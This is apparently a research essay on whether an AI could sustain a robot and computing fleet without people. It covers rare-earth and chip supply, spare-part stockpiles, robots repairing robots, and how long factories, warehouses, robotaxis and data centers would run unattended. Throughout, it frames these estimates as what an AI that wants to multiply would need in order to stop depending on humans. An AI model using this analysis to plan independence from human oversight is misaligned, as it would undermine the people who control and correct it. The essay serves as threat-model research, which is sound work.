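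China's export restrictions gave some evidence of how long factories can run on their stocks. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May 2025, less than two months after the restrictions began, because a supplier was short of magnets. China had not stopped exports completely, so a total loss of supply could have closed plants sooner.

The problem is who makes the magnets, because the amount robots need is small. If each humanoid contained 3 kilograms of them, a million would need 3,000 tons, or under 2 percent of the more than 200,000 tons the world makes in a year. An AI could also use motors without rare earths, but these motors are heavier for the same strength. The extra weight would hardly matter in a pump or conveyor, but in a wrist it would put more load on every joint above it.

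### Chips

A robot needs a powerful chip to run its AI model and many cheap ones to control motors, read sensors and manage the battery. A shortage of any of them can stop production. In 2021, carmakers left vehicles nearly finished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. The US Commerce Department found that chip users' median stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days in 2021.

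The most advanced chips are the hardest part of a robot to replace. A silicon wafer goes through about 1,000 steps over roughly three months, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Chips that control motors can be made with much older methods, so an AI might learn to make those first and save its stock of advanced chips for thinking.

UBTech has formed a joint venture with the chip company MetaX to develop a chip for robots. The partners plan to send the first design for manufacture in 2027 and start mass production in 2028. MetaX designs chips but has other companies make them, so the venture may give UBTech more control over the design without giving it a factory.

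Robots have also begun to enter chip plants. Texas Instruments has bought Walker S2s for its plants and supplies UBTech with components, so the robots could in principle help make chips for more robots. MERICS describes this as a potentially reciprocal supply chain. But it says UBTech's partnerships with technology companies have so far been limited to pilots and concept tests, and Texas Instruments mostly makes simple chips rather than the kind used to run large AI models.

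### How long spare parts would last

The earlier formula for stored chips also works for other spares. If a fleet of constant size runs nonstop and has one spare for every ten parts in use, the spares last about a tenth of the part's average working life. The gear's life is the 40,000 hours used earlier for a joint. The battery and chip figures also come from earlier estimates, and the 30 years for magnets is a rough guess.

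| Part | Average working life | How long a 10 percent stock lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 weeks |
| Joint gear | 4.6 years | 5 to 6 months |
| AI chip, by AI Impacts' figure | 5 to 7 years | 6 to 8 months |
| AI chip, if it lasts 20 years | 20 years | 2 years |
| Magnet | 30 years | 3 years |

Better batteries would help, and UBTech claims that the Walker S3's battery lasts 3,000 charges. But a stockpile of spare parts cannot extend a fleet's life indefinitely, because batteries age on the shelf, rubber seals harden and oil slowly separates from grease. Chips and magnets keep much better, provided they stay dry.

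Taking parts from broken robots could matter more than the stockpile. Suppose each robot has 30 joints with an average life of 40,000 hours and a constant failure rate, and there are no spares. Without repairs, half the robots would have stopped after about 38 days. But a robot that stops because of one bad joint still has 29 good ones. If other robots could move those joints to wherever they were needed, the fleet would take a little over three years to shrink by half, about 30 times as long, even with no new parts. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out wear and mistakes.

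Growing the fleet would use up a stockpile much faster. If an AI had 1,000 robots and enough chips for a million more, and doubled the fleet every year, the chips would run out in about ten years. A stockpile ten times larger would last only a little over three years longer. An AI that wants to multiply, as Cotra's definition requires, therefore has to learn to make chips by about the time its stockpile runs out, however large it is.

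### Could an AI restart a chip factory?

Lee doubts that having the machines would be enough. In their debate, Cotra and Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the factories and textbooks remained. Lee thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart production. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that nobody has written down, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. Lee expects similar gaps in written knowledge throughout the economy.

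The arithmetic of chipmaking supports his concern. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, about 37 percent of wafers come out right. At 99 percent, only about one in 23,000 does, so a newcomer who was fairly good at every step could still produce almost no usable wafers.

TSMC's factory in Arizona shows how much the experts matter even when they are available. In 2023 the company postponed production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help install the equipment. Production began in late 2024, about four and a half years after TSMC announced the project. Much of that time went into construction, so it doesn't show how long the knowledge took to transfer.

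Cotra expects companies to have trained AI on the specialists' work before anyone disappeared. Chip factories are a good place to try this because their machines already record settings and sensor readings in great detail. Lee accepted that an AI might by then have the information the others needed. But he suspected that factories had already automated most routine tasks, leaving people to fix machines when something went wrong. Those repairs are rarer and less uniform than ordinary production, so an AI would have fewer examples to learn from.

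Cotra's other reply is that AI could learn by trial and error. This would be slow in chipmaking because each complete trial takes about three months, which allows only four in a row each year. The AI could speed up the process by testing thousands of settings in parallel and measuring wafers after each step, as engineers do now, but it would still need spare parts, pure chemicals and working machines throughout. Better reasoning could reduce the number of trials but would not move wafers through the factory much faster.

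A case from the American nuclear weapons program gives some support to both Lee and Cotra. Workers in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made a secret material known as Fogbank until 1989. When the government later needed more of it to refurbish warheads, few records remained and most of the experts had left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that solving the problems had cost $69 million. Engineers discovered that a newer purification process was removing an essential impurity from one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known the impurity mattered, so training an AI on everything they knew would not have been enough. But experiments solved the problem in years rather than decades. Fogbank was only one material, though, and the engineers had a working economy to support them.

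This makes Lee's "decades" plausible for people or AI systems that start without access to the specialists, but less likely for AI systems that have already run the factories for years. Data on how often plants call in outside experts, and how often an AI could have solved the problem instead, would narrow the disagreement.

### Mapping the people in the supply chain

Cotra's proposed map of who does which jobs at TSMC and in the power industry could help test both her forecast and Lee's. If Lee is right that people will keep doing the last few percent of the work in many jobs, a map that recorded only the share of automated work could show rapid progress while the number of indispensable people barely changed.

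To be useful to both, the map would have to record how many people work at each step, what they do and how long production would continue without them. It would also have to record the number of alternative suppliers and the days of stock held between steps. Otherwise a mine that could close for six months without stopping production elsewhere would look as urgent as a chip factory whose customers have five days' supply.

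Researchers could start with one component instead of the whole economy. FANUC's servo amplifier would be a good choice because robots already do all of its assembly. They could trace the amplifier's chips, capacitors, copper and plastic back through each supplier to the mine or oil well, noting every step that still requires a person.

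## How far robots maintain and repair robots

Software now finds many of a robot's faults, but people do nearly all the physical maintenance and repair. Robots replace parts of other machines in a few places, including data centers and the International Space Station, but engineers designed most of those parts to be removed as single units.

### Nine steps to replace a wrist

Replacing a worn-out actuator in a humanoid's wrist takes about nine steps, and the table shows who typically does each one now.

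| Step | What it involves | Who does it today |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Noticing that the joint runs hot or misses its target | Software |
| Diagnose | Telling a worn gear from a loose cable | Software, with a technician for hard cases |
| Isolate | Stopping the robot, cutting its power, supporting the arm | Software stops it, a person does the rest |
| Open | Taking off covers and seals | A person |
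| Remove | Unplugging cables, undoing screws, lifting out the actuator | A person |
| Fit | Aligning the new actuator, tightening screws to the right force | A person |
| Reconnect | Plugging in cables and routing them so they don't get pinched | A person |
| Calibrate | Recording the joint's zero position | Software, after a person sets it up |
| Test | Moving the joint under load | Software, with a person watching |

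Software does best at the beginning and end of a repair because those steps mostly involve reading sensors and moving the robot's own joints. In the middle, the repairer has to work in a cramped space, undo screws that the maker may have glued to stop them shaking loose, and release connectors a few millimeters wide.

Mistakes are also more serious in a repair than in most factory jobs. A robot that drops a box can usually pick it up again, but one that strips a screw or tears a cable while repairing a worn wrist has made the repair harder. It may then have to continue from a situation nobody has practiced.

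### Faults that software can find or work around

Figure says its diagnostic system can find the root cause of a problem in minutes. It has also written "fallback ladders", which let a robot with a minor fault recover safely or keep working at lower performance. For example, a robot with a hot wrist might slow down, then switch to its other hand, then walk out of the way and stop. Figure uses these tools on its working fleet, so they count as routine service, although it has not published how often the diagnosis is right.

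Figure's robots do much of their own testing. Before leaving the factory, each new robot goes through more than 80 functional tests and exercises such as squats, shoulder presses and jogging, with thousands of repetitions. The same exercises could show whether a repaired robot is fit to return to work.

The company is rapidly expanding its service operation. It has developed tools for servicing robots at its headquarters, at customers' sites and in homes, and procedures for fleet-wide recalls and upgrades. Better diagnosis has evidently not removed the need for technicians, though it probably saves them time.

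Recalls suggest that shared defects are a particular danger for robots that repair one another. If every robot in a fleet has the same weak wrist, the repair robots' wrists will start to fail at about the same time as those of the robots they repair. Operators could reduce this risk by using some repair robots of a different design, or by keeping a few out of regular use.

In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a six-legged laboratory robot with a broken leg could learn a new way to walk in less than two minutes, without repair. The researchers had already used a simulation to find about 13,000 gaits and estimate the speed of each. After the damage, the robot tried a promising gait, measured its speed and adjusted its estimates for similar gaits. It repeated this until it found a gait nearly as fast as the highest remaining estimate.

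A damaged robot that can limp to a workshop still has a worn part, but it does not need a technician to come to it. This matters most at remote sites.

### GMO's robot ambulance

In September 2026 the Japanese internet company GMO unveiled a van for humanoids that break down at work. It can carry engineers, repair equipment and replacement robots, according to Euronews' *Japanese company unveils 'robot ambulance' for on-site humanoid repairs* (2026). *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that GMO planned to start using it that month, with an engineer on board. People do the repairs in this early commercial service.

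Carrying replacement robots is sensible because the customer can go back to work at once, and the engineers can take the broken robot to a workshop instead of diagnosing it on a factory floor.

GMO has been an authorized distributor in Japan of robots from the Chinese maker Unitree since June. It stresses that putting humanoids to work takes much more support than selling them (GMO, 2026). Jun Yan, a former executive of the ride-hailing company DiDi, thinks the practical test is whether GMO's technicians get the training, spare parts and software access to fix routine failures without waiting for Unitree. The airline JAL, whose humanoids work at Tokyo's Haneda airport, would also need to know when engineers in China take over a problem.

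Of these needs, AI could most easily take over the advice from China. Cotra imagines AI directing workers through earpieces. Similarly, an AI that knew the robot's design could tell a technician in Tokyo which part to replace, though GMO would still need the technician.

Jiji Press' *GMO Opens R&D Base for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that GMO wants its Tokyo laboratory to have 100 humanoids and 100 robot engineers. The laboratory is meant to test new uses for robots, so its planned staffing doesn't indicate how many people are needed for maintenance.

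### Where robots already replace parts

Data centers are among the easiest places for a robot to do repairs. A hard drive typically sits in a tray with a handle, at a known position in a rack, and plugs into one connector at the back. In 2021 the Chinese company Alibaba announced a wheeled robot with an arm that could find a failed drive and replace it in as little as four minutes. One would need to know how many drives such robots replace in an ordinary month to tell whether this is routine service or still a trial.

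Cables are harder for a robot to handle, but it can manage them if engineers design the whole cabinet for the task. The American company Telescent sells a system for routine use in which a small robot moves fiber-optic connections among about 1,000 ports. Microsoft researchers have built laboratory robots that handle and clean fiber-optic connectors in more ordinary equipment. None of these machines repairs another robot, but a robot that can replace drives helps maintain the computers that an AI runs on.

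The best example of a robot repairing a robot is Dextre, a two-armed Canadian machine that has worked on the outside of the International Space Station since 2008. In 2014 it replaced a camera on Canadarm2, the station's main robot arm, because the camera was producing hazy pictures. Dextre regularly replaces other equipment too, but flight controllers on the ground plan and command its movements. The station's designers also gave many of its external units standard fixtures that a robot can grip and bolts it can turn.

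Astronauts have done the more difficult repairs to Canadarm2. In 2002, before the robot Dextre arrived, two astronauts replaced one of the arm's wrist joints during a spacewalk. Astronauts also replaced one of its worn grippers in 2017, when Dextre was already on the station. Spacewalks are dangerous and expensive, so the agencies had good reason to use Dextre if they thought it could do the job well enough.

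In a laboratory experiment at Columbia University, Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and their colleagues tested a different approach, which they call robot metabolism (*Science Advances*, 2025). They made identical bars that can lengthen and shorten and have magnets at both ends. The bars joined into flat shapes and then into three-dimensional robots. One robot, a pyramid with a triangular base, picked up an extra bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it at least 66 percent faster downhill. Such a robot can also drop a broken bar and attach a working one.

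The magnets make opening, fitting and reconnecting very easy. But each bar already contains a motor and battery, and the robots cannot repair the inside of a bar or make a new one. The experiment is good evidence that robots can swap simple modules, but weak evidence that they can repair a machine as strong and precise as a factory arm.

### Do robots need better minds or better hands?

In their debate, Cotra leaned toward robots' minds as the main obstacle, while Lee stressed their hands and durability. He noted that dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force.

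In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, argues that robots cannot learn to use their hands well from videos because videos do not record what the fingers feel. He describes an experiment in which a person took several times as long to light a match after an anesthetic had numbed their fingertips.

The experiment shows how much touch helps, but the person eventually lit the match. Slow work may be acceptable for repairs. If breakdowns were rare, a fleet could keep running even if a robot took five hours to replace a wrist that a technician could replace in one. Collier also mentioned the argument that robots could make up for poor touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars supplement their cameras with lidar and radar.

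One way to tell whether a robot is limited by its controller or its hands is to improve the controller and keep the robot the same. The robotics company XDOF did nearly this with two-armed robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts at 16 tasks, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in 41.2 percent two months later. XDOF repeats each task 30 times. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in 143 valid attempts. The robots' hands were evidently good enough to spread out a T-shirt before the controller improved.

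Other results show a similar trend. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot-control tests. The share of tasks that the best program completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 percent over the next three months. Performance on precision tasks, which had not measurably improved during that year, also rose sharply. Two general language models now lead Playground's ranking, ahead of every program designed specially for robots. Still, the robots are slow and have not mastered most of the tasks that use real hardware.

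In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes an OpenAI employee who connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams thought the results were astonishingly good by the fifth attempt. Painting takes far less force than loosening a tight bolt, but the example shows how much a better model can do with cheap hardware.

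In another experiment, from Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), several language models controlled the same simulated humanoid, which had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then tried ten new scenes. Across ten tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Since the body was the same, the gap came from the models.

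But some tasks were too hard for every model. Only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model put any laundry in the washing machine. The hands may have been inadequate, or the models may have lacked the skill to use them. Artificial Analysis could test this by having people control the same simulated robot. If they could load the laundry, the robot would not need better hands.

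The same comparison would work for repairs. People would use a real humanoid by remote control to replace another robot's wrist, and then an AI would try the same job with the same humanoid. If the people succeeded and the AI failed, Cotra would be right about that job. If both failed, Lee's doubts about the hands would look much stronger. There is already one such result from Dextre, whose mechanical hands people can use to replace equipment that has suitable fixtures.

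### Why the best-known tests do not measure repair

Google DeepMind's most impressive result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the humanoid Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins and put them in containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model tracked the overall task while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time, but Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line.

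According to 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), the head of Apptronik, which makes Apollo, said a few weeks of more training had greatly improved performance, which fell only slightly on the real production line. If repair skills transferred as easily, a maker could train robots in a workshop and send them to many factories.

Picking up brackets is only a small part of a repair. The robot handles loose parts of known shapes and does not have to diagnose anything, undo a fastener or check whether another machine works afterwards. Even a 96 percent success rate would be too low for a long repair if the robot could not retry failed steps. At that rate for each of the nine steps, it would complete only about 69 percent of repairs, compared with 91 percent if each step succeeded 99 percent of the time.

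One of the simulated humanoid's tasks, fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, resembles part of a repair. GPT-6.2 Astra did this correctly in all ten episodes. But the cart was ready for the part, whereas a repairer has to remove the old part first and deal with anything the failure damaged. A simulation may also leave out the dirt, seized bolts and brittle plastic that make old machines hard to repair.

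Fitting a part can be much harder than removing one. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the model preceding Gemini Robotics 2.5, using human-like hands, succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in. Removing a bulb mainly requires turning it the right way, while fitting one requires lining up the threads, which takes more precise control. At these rates, a robot given one attempt at each step would complete about a third of bulb changes and leave more than half of the lamps with no working bulb.

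Better control might also let robots fit parts that they cannot fit today. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts, while the earlier model never succeeded. Its success rate at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from zero to 52 percent. These are laboratory results on short tasks, but they suggest that a robot that fails to fit a part may not need different hands.

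None of these tests measures durability. Simulated robots don't wear out, and an AI model's success rate can double in two months without making an elbow motor last any longer. Present evidence favors Cotra's view of what keeps robots from doing delicate work, but Lee's point that robots break down too often still stands.

The less durable the robots are, the better the repairs also have to be. Suppose one repair in 50 damages a robot beyond repair. Half the fleet would be gone after about 34 repairs per robot. That would take eight months if each robot broke down once a week, or 34 years if each broke down once a year.

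### Making repair easier without better hands

Lee's idea of giving machines bigger knobs could also apply to the robots themselves. A designer could put the whole wrist in a module that slides into place, locks with one large lever and connects its power and data automatically. The module could store its own calibration, so the robot would be ready to test as soon as the lever closed. Several humanoids already swap their batteries in much this way.

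If an ordinary robot wrist had 12 screws and three cables, replacing it would take 30 operations, because each screw and cable has to be undone and then refitted. A robot that did each operation correctly 99 percent of the time would complete 74 percent of replacements. If the wrist were a module that took only two operations to replace, one to remove it and one to insert the new one, the same robot would succeed 98 percent of the time.

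Modules have drawbacks, so makers do not use them everywhere. The levers and connectors can work loose, and they add weight, which is a serious problem at the end of an arm. Modules also make a fleet use up parts faster. If one of the three motors in a wrist module fails, replacing the module wastes two good motors unless somebody opens it to recover them.

Airlines deal with this by having mechanics quickly replace a faulty electronic box at the airport and leaving the more difficult repair to specialists in a workshop. If robots did the replacements, a fleet would need skilled people in only a few workshops. This partly answers Lee's argument about scattered work. If all the repairs for the 1,000 remote sites in the earlier example could be done in one workshop, 125 people would be enough instead of 1,000. But some work, such as clearing a rockfall at a mine, has to be done on site, so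 some sites would still need a person or a more capable robot.

Modular design would therefore reduce the number of people an AI needed well before the AI could do without them. It would also let a fleet fit its best hands to the robots that most needed them. Cotra asked whether someone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, and whether the obstacle was a lack of knowledge or a lack of profit. If only one robot in 20 did repairs, giving each repair robot a $100,000 pair of hands would add an average of $5,000 per robot across the fleet. The other 19 could use simple grippers.

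### A test for a fleet that repairs itself

A cheap first test would have one humanoid replace another's wrist actuator without anyone touching or remotely controlling either robot. The repairer would have to do all nine steps, and the repaired robot would then have to work a full shift. If the first 59 repairs all succeeded, the experimenters could be 95 percent confident that the true success rate was above 95 percent. They should also include some false alarms and cable faults to test whether the repairer can tell when the actuator needs replacing.

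A company could test a whole fleet by putting 30 humanoids in a closed building with power, ordinary factory work and a stock of spare parts. People would stay out for 90 days and give no remote help. If the robots had a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 1,000 hours, they would break down about 65 times. Without repairs, only three or four would still be working at the end. To pass, the fleet would have to produce the normal amount, repair its own chargers and tools when they broke, and finish with at least 27 robots working.

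A second group of 30 robots, doing the same work without spare parts or repair tools, would show how much of the result came from repair and how much from good hardware. The company would also have to count the parts used and the robots wrecked, because a large enough stockpile could make up for poor repairs for 90 days. New robots would wear little in that time, so at least some of the 30 should start the test with joints that have already run for 20,000 hours.

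## How long today's automation would run if everyone left

Engineers have carefully prepared machines simpler than humanoid robots and left them unattended for weeks, and in a few cases for years. Nobody has yet shut 30 humanoids in a building for 90 days. If everybody disappeared on an ordinary working day, a car-body line would probably stop within an hour or two and a robotic warehouse within half a day. A few chips running on solar panels might last a year or two.

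### Factories that run through the weekend

The longest claimed run for an unattended factory is 30 days. *Direct input and output system* (Kusuda, 2008) describes how FANUC set out to manufacture continuously for 720 hours with nobody present. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) also gives 30 days, but only as "one estimate", with an output of 50 robots a day. FANUC's own *Introduction of Factories* now makes a smaller claim, that its machining cells can run unmanned for long hours, "including nights and weekends". A weekend, counted from Friday evening to Monday morning, is about 60 hours.

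At 50 robots a day, a month-long run would need parts for 1,500 robots and space for the finished ones. The line would stop if it ran out of either. Kusuda complains that most accounts credit FANUC's intelligent robots and leave out the material-handling system, which Tetsuro Mori of the Japanese company Seibu Electric created.

Fabco-Air, a Florida maker of pneumatic valves, shows what a typical unattended run involves. During the day shift, workers set up the lathes, check the first parts and load magazines with metal bar. The lathes then run all night or all weekend. In the early years, a lathe that stopped on an error automatically called an employee, who had to get up and restart it. Operators now check a dashboard on their phones, and may leave a stopped lathe alone if its metal would have run out in two hours anyway.

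Other plants have removed some of these stops. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant where 13 groups of machine tools and robots make robot components. If a camera fails to find a part, the system repeats the step without stopping. FANUC considers preventing such minor stoppages key to running the plant, but it has not yet automated visual inspection or the checking of screws. Seisanzai Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019) describes a Japanese machine-tool plant that runs unmanned for up to 72 hours, partly because machines also handle the cutting oil and metal chips. Yamafuji (2009), in *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots*, observed that even a plant that had automated all its direct work still needed people to fix problems after a stoppage.

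### Sealed servers, a crewless ship and a drifting float

In 2018 Microsoft lowered a steel tube with 864 servers to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. Nobody could reach the servers, so the team running the project, called Natick, took failed ones offline. Only eight failed, according to ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years*. That is less than half a percent a year and an eighth of Microsoft's rate on land. The team thought the main reasons were the dry nitrogen in the tube, which corrodes equipment less than oxygen does, and the absence of technicians, who can cause failures by bumping into things.

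Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* questions the comparison, because the servers on land may have been different or carried heavier workloads. Project Natick also relied on people outside the tube to monitor it and keep the electricity on. Microsoft has since dropped the project.

Defiant, a 180-foot ship built for the American military research agency DARPA, has no bunks, galley or passageways. Its designers aimed for up to a year at sea without human intervention, according to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*. Its first ocean voyage, in September 2025, covered more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days. It sailed another 1,000 before returning to port at the end of the month, and engineers spent the winter making it more reliable. MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026) gives its endurance as up to 90 days. A contractor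 is now fitting an electrical system that can fix some of its own faults and restart high-voltage equipment remotely, which once required a technician.

A smaller American navy boat made a record eight-day autonomous voyage without a crew or escort in 2026, according to Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026). The U.S. Navy (2024) reported that six teams had each run ship engines for 720 hours (30 days) with no maintenance or human intervention allowed. Those engines ran on test stands, so the tests did not show whether a ship could steer, avoid other ships or survive a storm for that long.

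Argo floats, which measure the temperature and saltiness of the ocean, do much better. A ship drops one overboard, and it typically works for four or five years on its original batteries. About every ten days, the float pumps oil into an external bladder to rise from 2,000 meters, then sends its readings to a satellite. It completes about 180 of these cycles in five years, while Figure's humanoid at BMW was supposed to complete 180 of its own in just over four hours.

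A machine can work for decades without anyone touching it and still depend on people. The Voyager 1 spacecraft had been flying for 46 years when a memory chip failed in 2023 and the data it sent back became unreadable. Engineers on Earth spent about five months finding the fault and moving the affected software to other parts of the memory.

These machines last because they have little to do that can go wrong. They operate in nitrogen or open water, or handle one kind of metal bar, and none has to pick up an unfamiliar object. They carry their fuel and materials or draw power through a cable, and Natick had so many servers that losing eight hardly mattered. They are therefore quite a good guide to how long a computer in a sealed box would run, but a poor one for a busy warehouse.

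### What happens to AI chips that nobody replaces

Operators of large AI data centers publish better failure figures than robot makers do. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that over two years, an average of 2 percent of the servers in one cluster crashed each month, and 5 percent in the worst case. The main cause was the board that holds the AI chips. The manufacturer usually had to repair it, though IBM's staff could replace ordinary memory.

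IBM keeps about 10 percent of its servers in reserve. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, estimated from two and a half years of errors on another system that operators would need 5 to 20 percent extra. If repairs stopped and a fraction f of the remaining servers failed for good each month, the share left after n months would be:

capacity = (1 − f)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 2 percent a month, IBM's reserve would last about five months, and half the servers would still be working after nearly three years. At 5 percent a month, the reserve would last two months, and half the servers would have failed in just over a year.

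Operators can keep more capacity if they use the working parts of broken servers. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* implies that about 9 percent of the chips in a Meta cluster would fail each year. If each server has eight chips and shuts down when one fails, only 47 percent of servers will still be running after a year. If servers keep running on their remaining chips, 91 percent of the capacity will remain.

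Cloud companies normally shut down a server with a hardware fault until a technician repairs it, according to *Hyrax*, by Manousakis, Hsu and colleagues. The paper presents a way to keep ordinary cloud servers working with failed components, and Microsoft's *A fail-in-place approach for sustainable server operations* reports that this approach reduces repairs by 60 percent. It is one of the cheapest ways to make a data center less dependent on people, since most of the change is in software.

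The table gives the share of machines still working if nobody repairs them. The calculation uses constant failure rates, although old machines may fail faster.

| Failure rate | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM servers, worst month (5% a month) | 54% | 16% | 5% |
| IBM servers, average (2% a month) | 78% | 48% | 30% |
| Meta's chips (9% a year) | 91% | 75% | 62% |
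| Natick servers (about 0.5% a year) | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

Some much higher failure counts include every interruption to a job, not just permanent server losses. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Meta training job on about 32,000 chips averaged 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, 78 percent of them caused by hardware. One bad server can interrupt a job many times. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to only seven servers. Assuming that each hardware interruption destroyed a server would therefore overstate the losses, with half the servers gone in about 13 months.

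How much a failure disrupts computing also depends on the type of work. When 100,000 chips train one model in step, a failure stops them all about every 18 minutes, and restarting takes up to ten minutes. Meta raised the share of time spent on useful work from 44 to 80 percent by dividing the chips into groups that could continue without one another. Failures would disrupt an AI running as thousands of separate copies even less, because a broken server would stop only the copies on it. Meta's software already finds and removes many faulty servers automatically. People often needed hours or days to investigate the numerical errors, though a capable AI could probably do most of that work.

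Chips can also last much longer than these failure rates might suggest. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, notes that Google claims to have eight-year-old AI chips in full use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020. Technicians look after those machines, so the examples are better evidence of how long chips remain useful than of how long they would run unattended. But they suggest that AI Impacts' estimate of five to seven years is too short as a physical limit on a chip's life.

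In a neglected data center, other equipment would probably fail before the chips. Network switches are fairly reliable, since only 0.051 percent of Alibaba's rack switches have a critical error or crash in a month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Cooling is a greater risk. Thousands of chips may share a few pumps and chillers, and if these stop, the chips have to shut down within minutes.

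Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, designs a data center in orbit, where technicians can hardly ever go. It draws 1 megawatt and has 200 removable computer units. He assumes 24 of them fail or wear out each year, so without replacements half would be left after nearly six years. He would store 21 spares to be about 99 percent sure of having enough until the next delivery six months later. He also divides the data center into ten sections with separate power and cooling, so that a failed pump cannot shut down the whole data center.

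At 1 megawatt, Turyshev's robots would carry out about 400 standard operations a year, mostly planned upgrades. He wants no more than one in 1,000 to end in a problem that the robots' ordinary retries and backups cannot resolve. At that rate, such a problem would occur every two and a half years at 1 megawatt, but every nine days at 100 megawatts. He also warns that a bad production batch or a faulty software update could disable many units at once.

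### Four estimates

In the estimates below, a system counts as stopped once its output falls below half of normal. The robots and software are those of late 2026, and no AI takes over the missing people's work. The grid lasts between a few hours and several days.

#### A car-body line

Robots on a car-body line weld pressed panels into a shell. Suppose the line has ten robot cells in a row, with no half-finished bodies stored between them. At Sickler's average of 87 minutes between stoppages per cell, the line would stop about every nine minutes. A very good line might do as well as one average cell, so a line would run for roughly 10 to 90 minutes before stopping.

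The other limits would take longer to stop the line. Racks beside it might hold enough panels for one to four hours, and forklift drivers normally restock them. In a line of 100 arms, the first breakdown would come after two to 17 days, and the control computers would probably run for weeks. Assured power would not extend the run, because the line would already have stopped.

#### A robotic warehouse

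Many robotic warehouses would stop at once because people still pick or pack the goods. The clothing warehouse described in the World Economic Forum's *Uniqlo replaced 90% of staff at its Tokyo warehouse with robots* (2018) kept a tenth of its staff. If those workers handle every order, nothing would ship after they left.

A more favorable case is a warehouse with 100 mobile robots and machines that do all the picking and packing. Operators do not publish how often their robots need help in person, so suppose each robot needs it once every 100 hours. The first would get stuck after an hour on average and the twentieth after about 22. One stuck robot in the main aisle could block the rest, though a well-planned floor might keep running with 20 stuck. But finished orders would fill the loading docks in perhaps two to 12 hours, since nobody would drive the trucks away.

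The warehouse would run for one to 12 hours, and assured power would again make little difference. If the robots needed help only once in 1,000 hours, full docks would usually stop the warehouse before the robots did. Wheels and scanners would last for months.

#### A robotaxi fleet

How long robotaxis could keep making trips without passengers would depend on the time of day everyone left. If it happened on a weekday afternoon, ordinary cars would lose their drivers in the middle of the road, and the robotaxis would probably be stuck within two hours. If it happened at four in the morning, the streets might stay clear enough for the fleet to run until its batteries were empty.

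An electric car that uses 6 to 8 kilowatts in city traffic, including its computers, can drive for 10 to 13 hours on an 80-kilowatt-hour battery. If the average car started half charged, half the fleet would be out of power in five to seven hours. People usually plug in the cars today, so electricity at the depot would not help unless a machine could do it.

Suppose the chargers could connect themselves and the roads were clear. Waymo's figures for February work out to about 19 rides per car per day. If one ride in 20 ended with the car waiting for a person, half the fleet would be stuck after 17 hours. At one ride in 100, it would take nearly four days. Dirt on the sensors would be the next problem, followed by worn tires after several months.

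#### A small solar site

The last case is one server with eight AI chips, about 140 solar panels, batteries and two humanoids that clean the panels for an hour a week. The site counts as working as long as the server does. Suppose the inverter, the battery controller and the cooling system each last ten years on average, and any failure stops the server. Their yearly failure rates add to the server's own:

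time with an even chance of survival = 0.693 ÷ (server rate + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)

This gives nine months at IBM's worst rate, 15 months at its average and 27 months at Natick's. If power were assured, the inverter and battery controller would drop out of the sum, and the range would rise to between one and seven years.

The robots would be much less reliable than the server. AGIBOT's best published result implies about 56 hours of work between failures, enough for about a year at one hour a week. Cleaning panels outdoors is harder than loading tablets in a factory, so the first failure would probably come sooner. The server would then keep running on whatever power the dusty panels produced.

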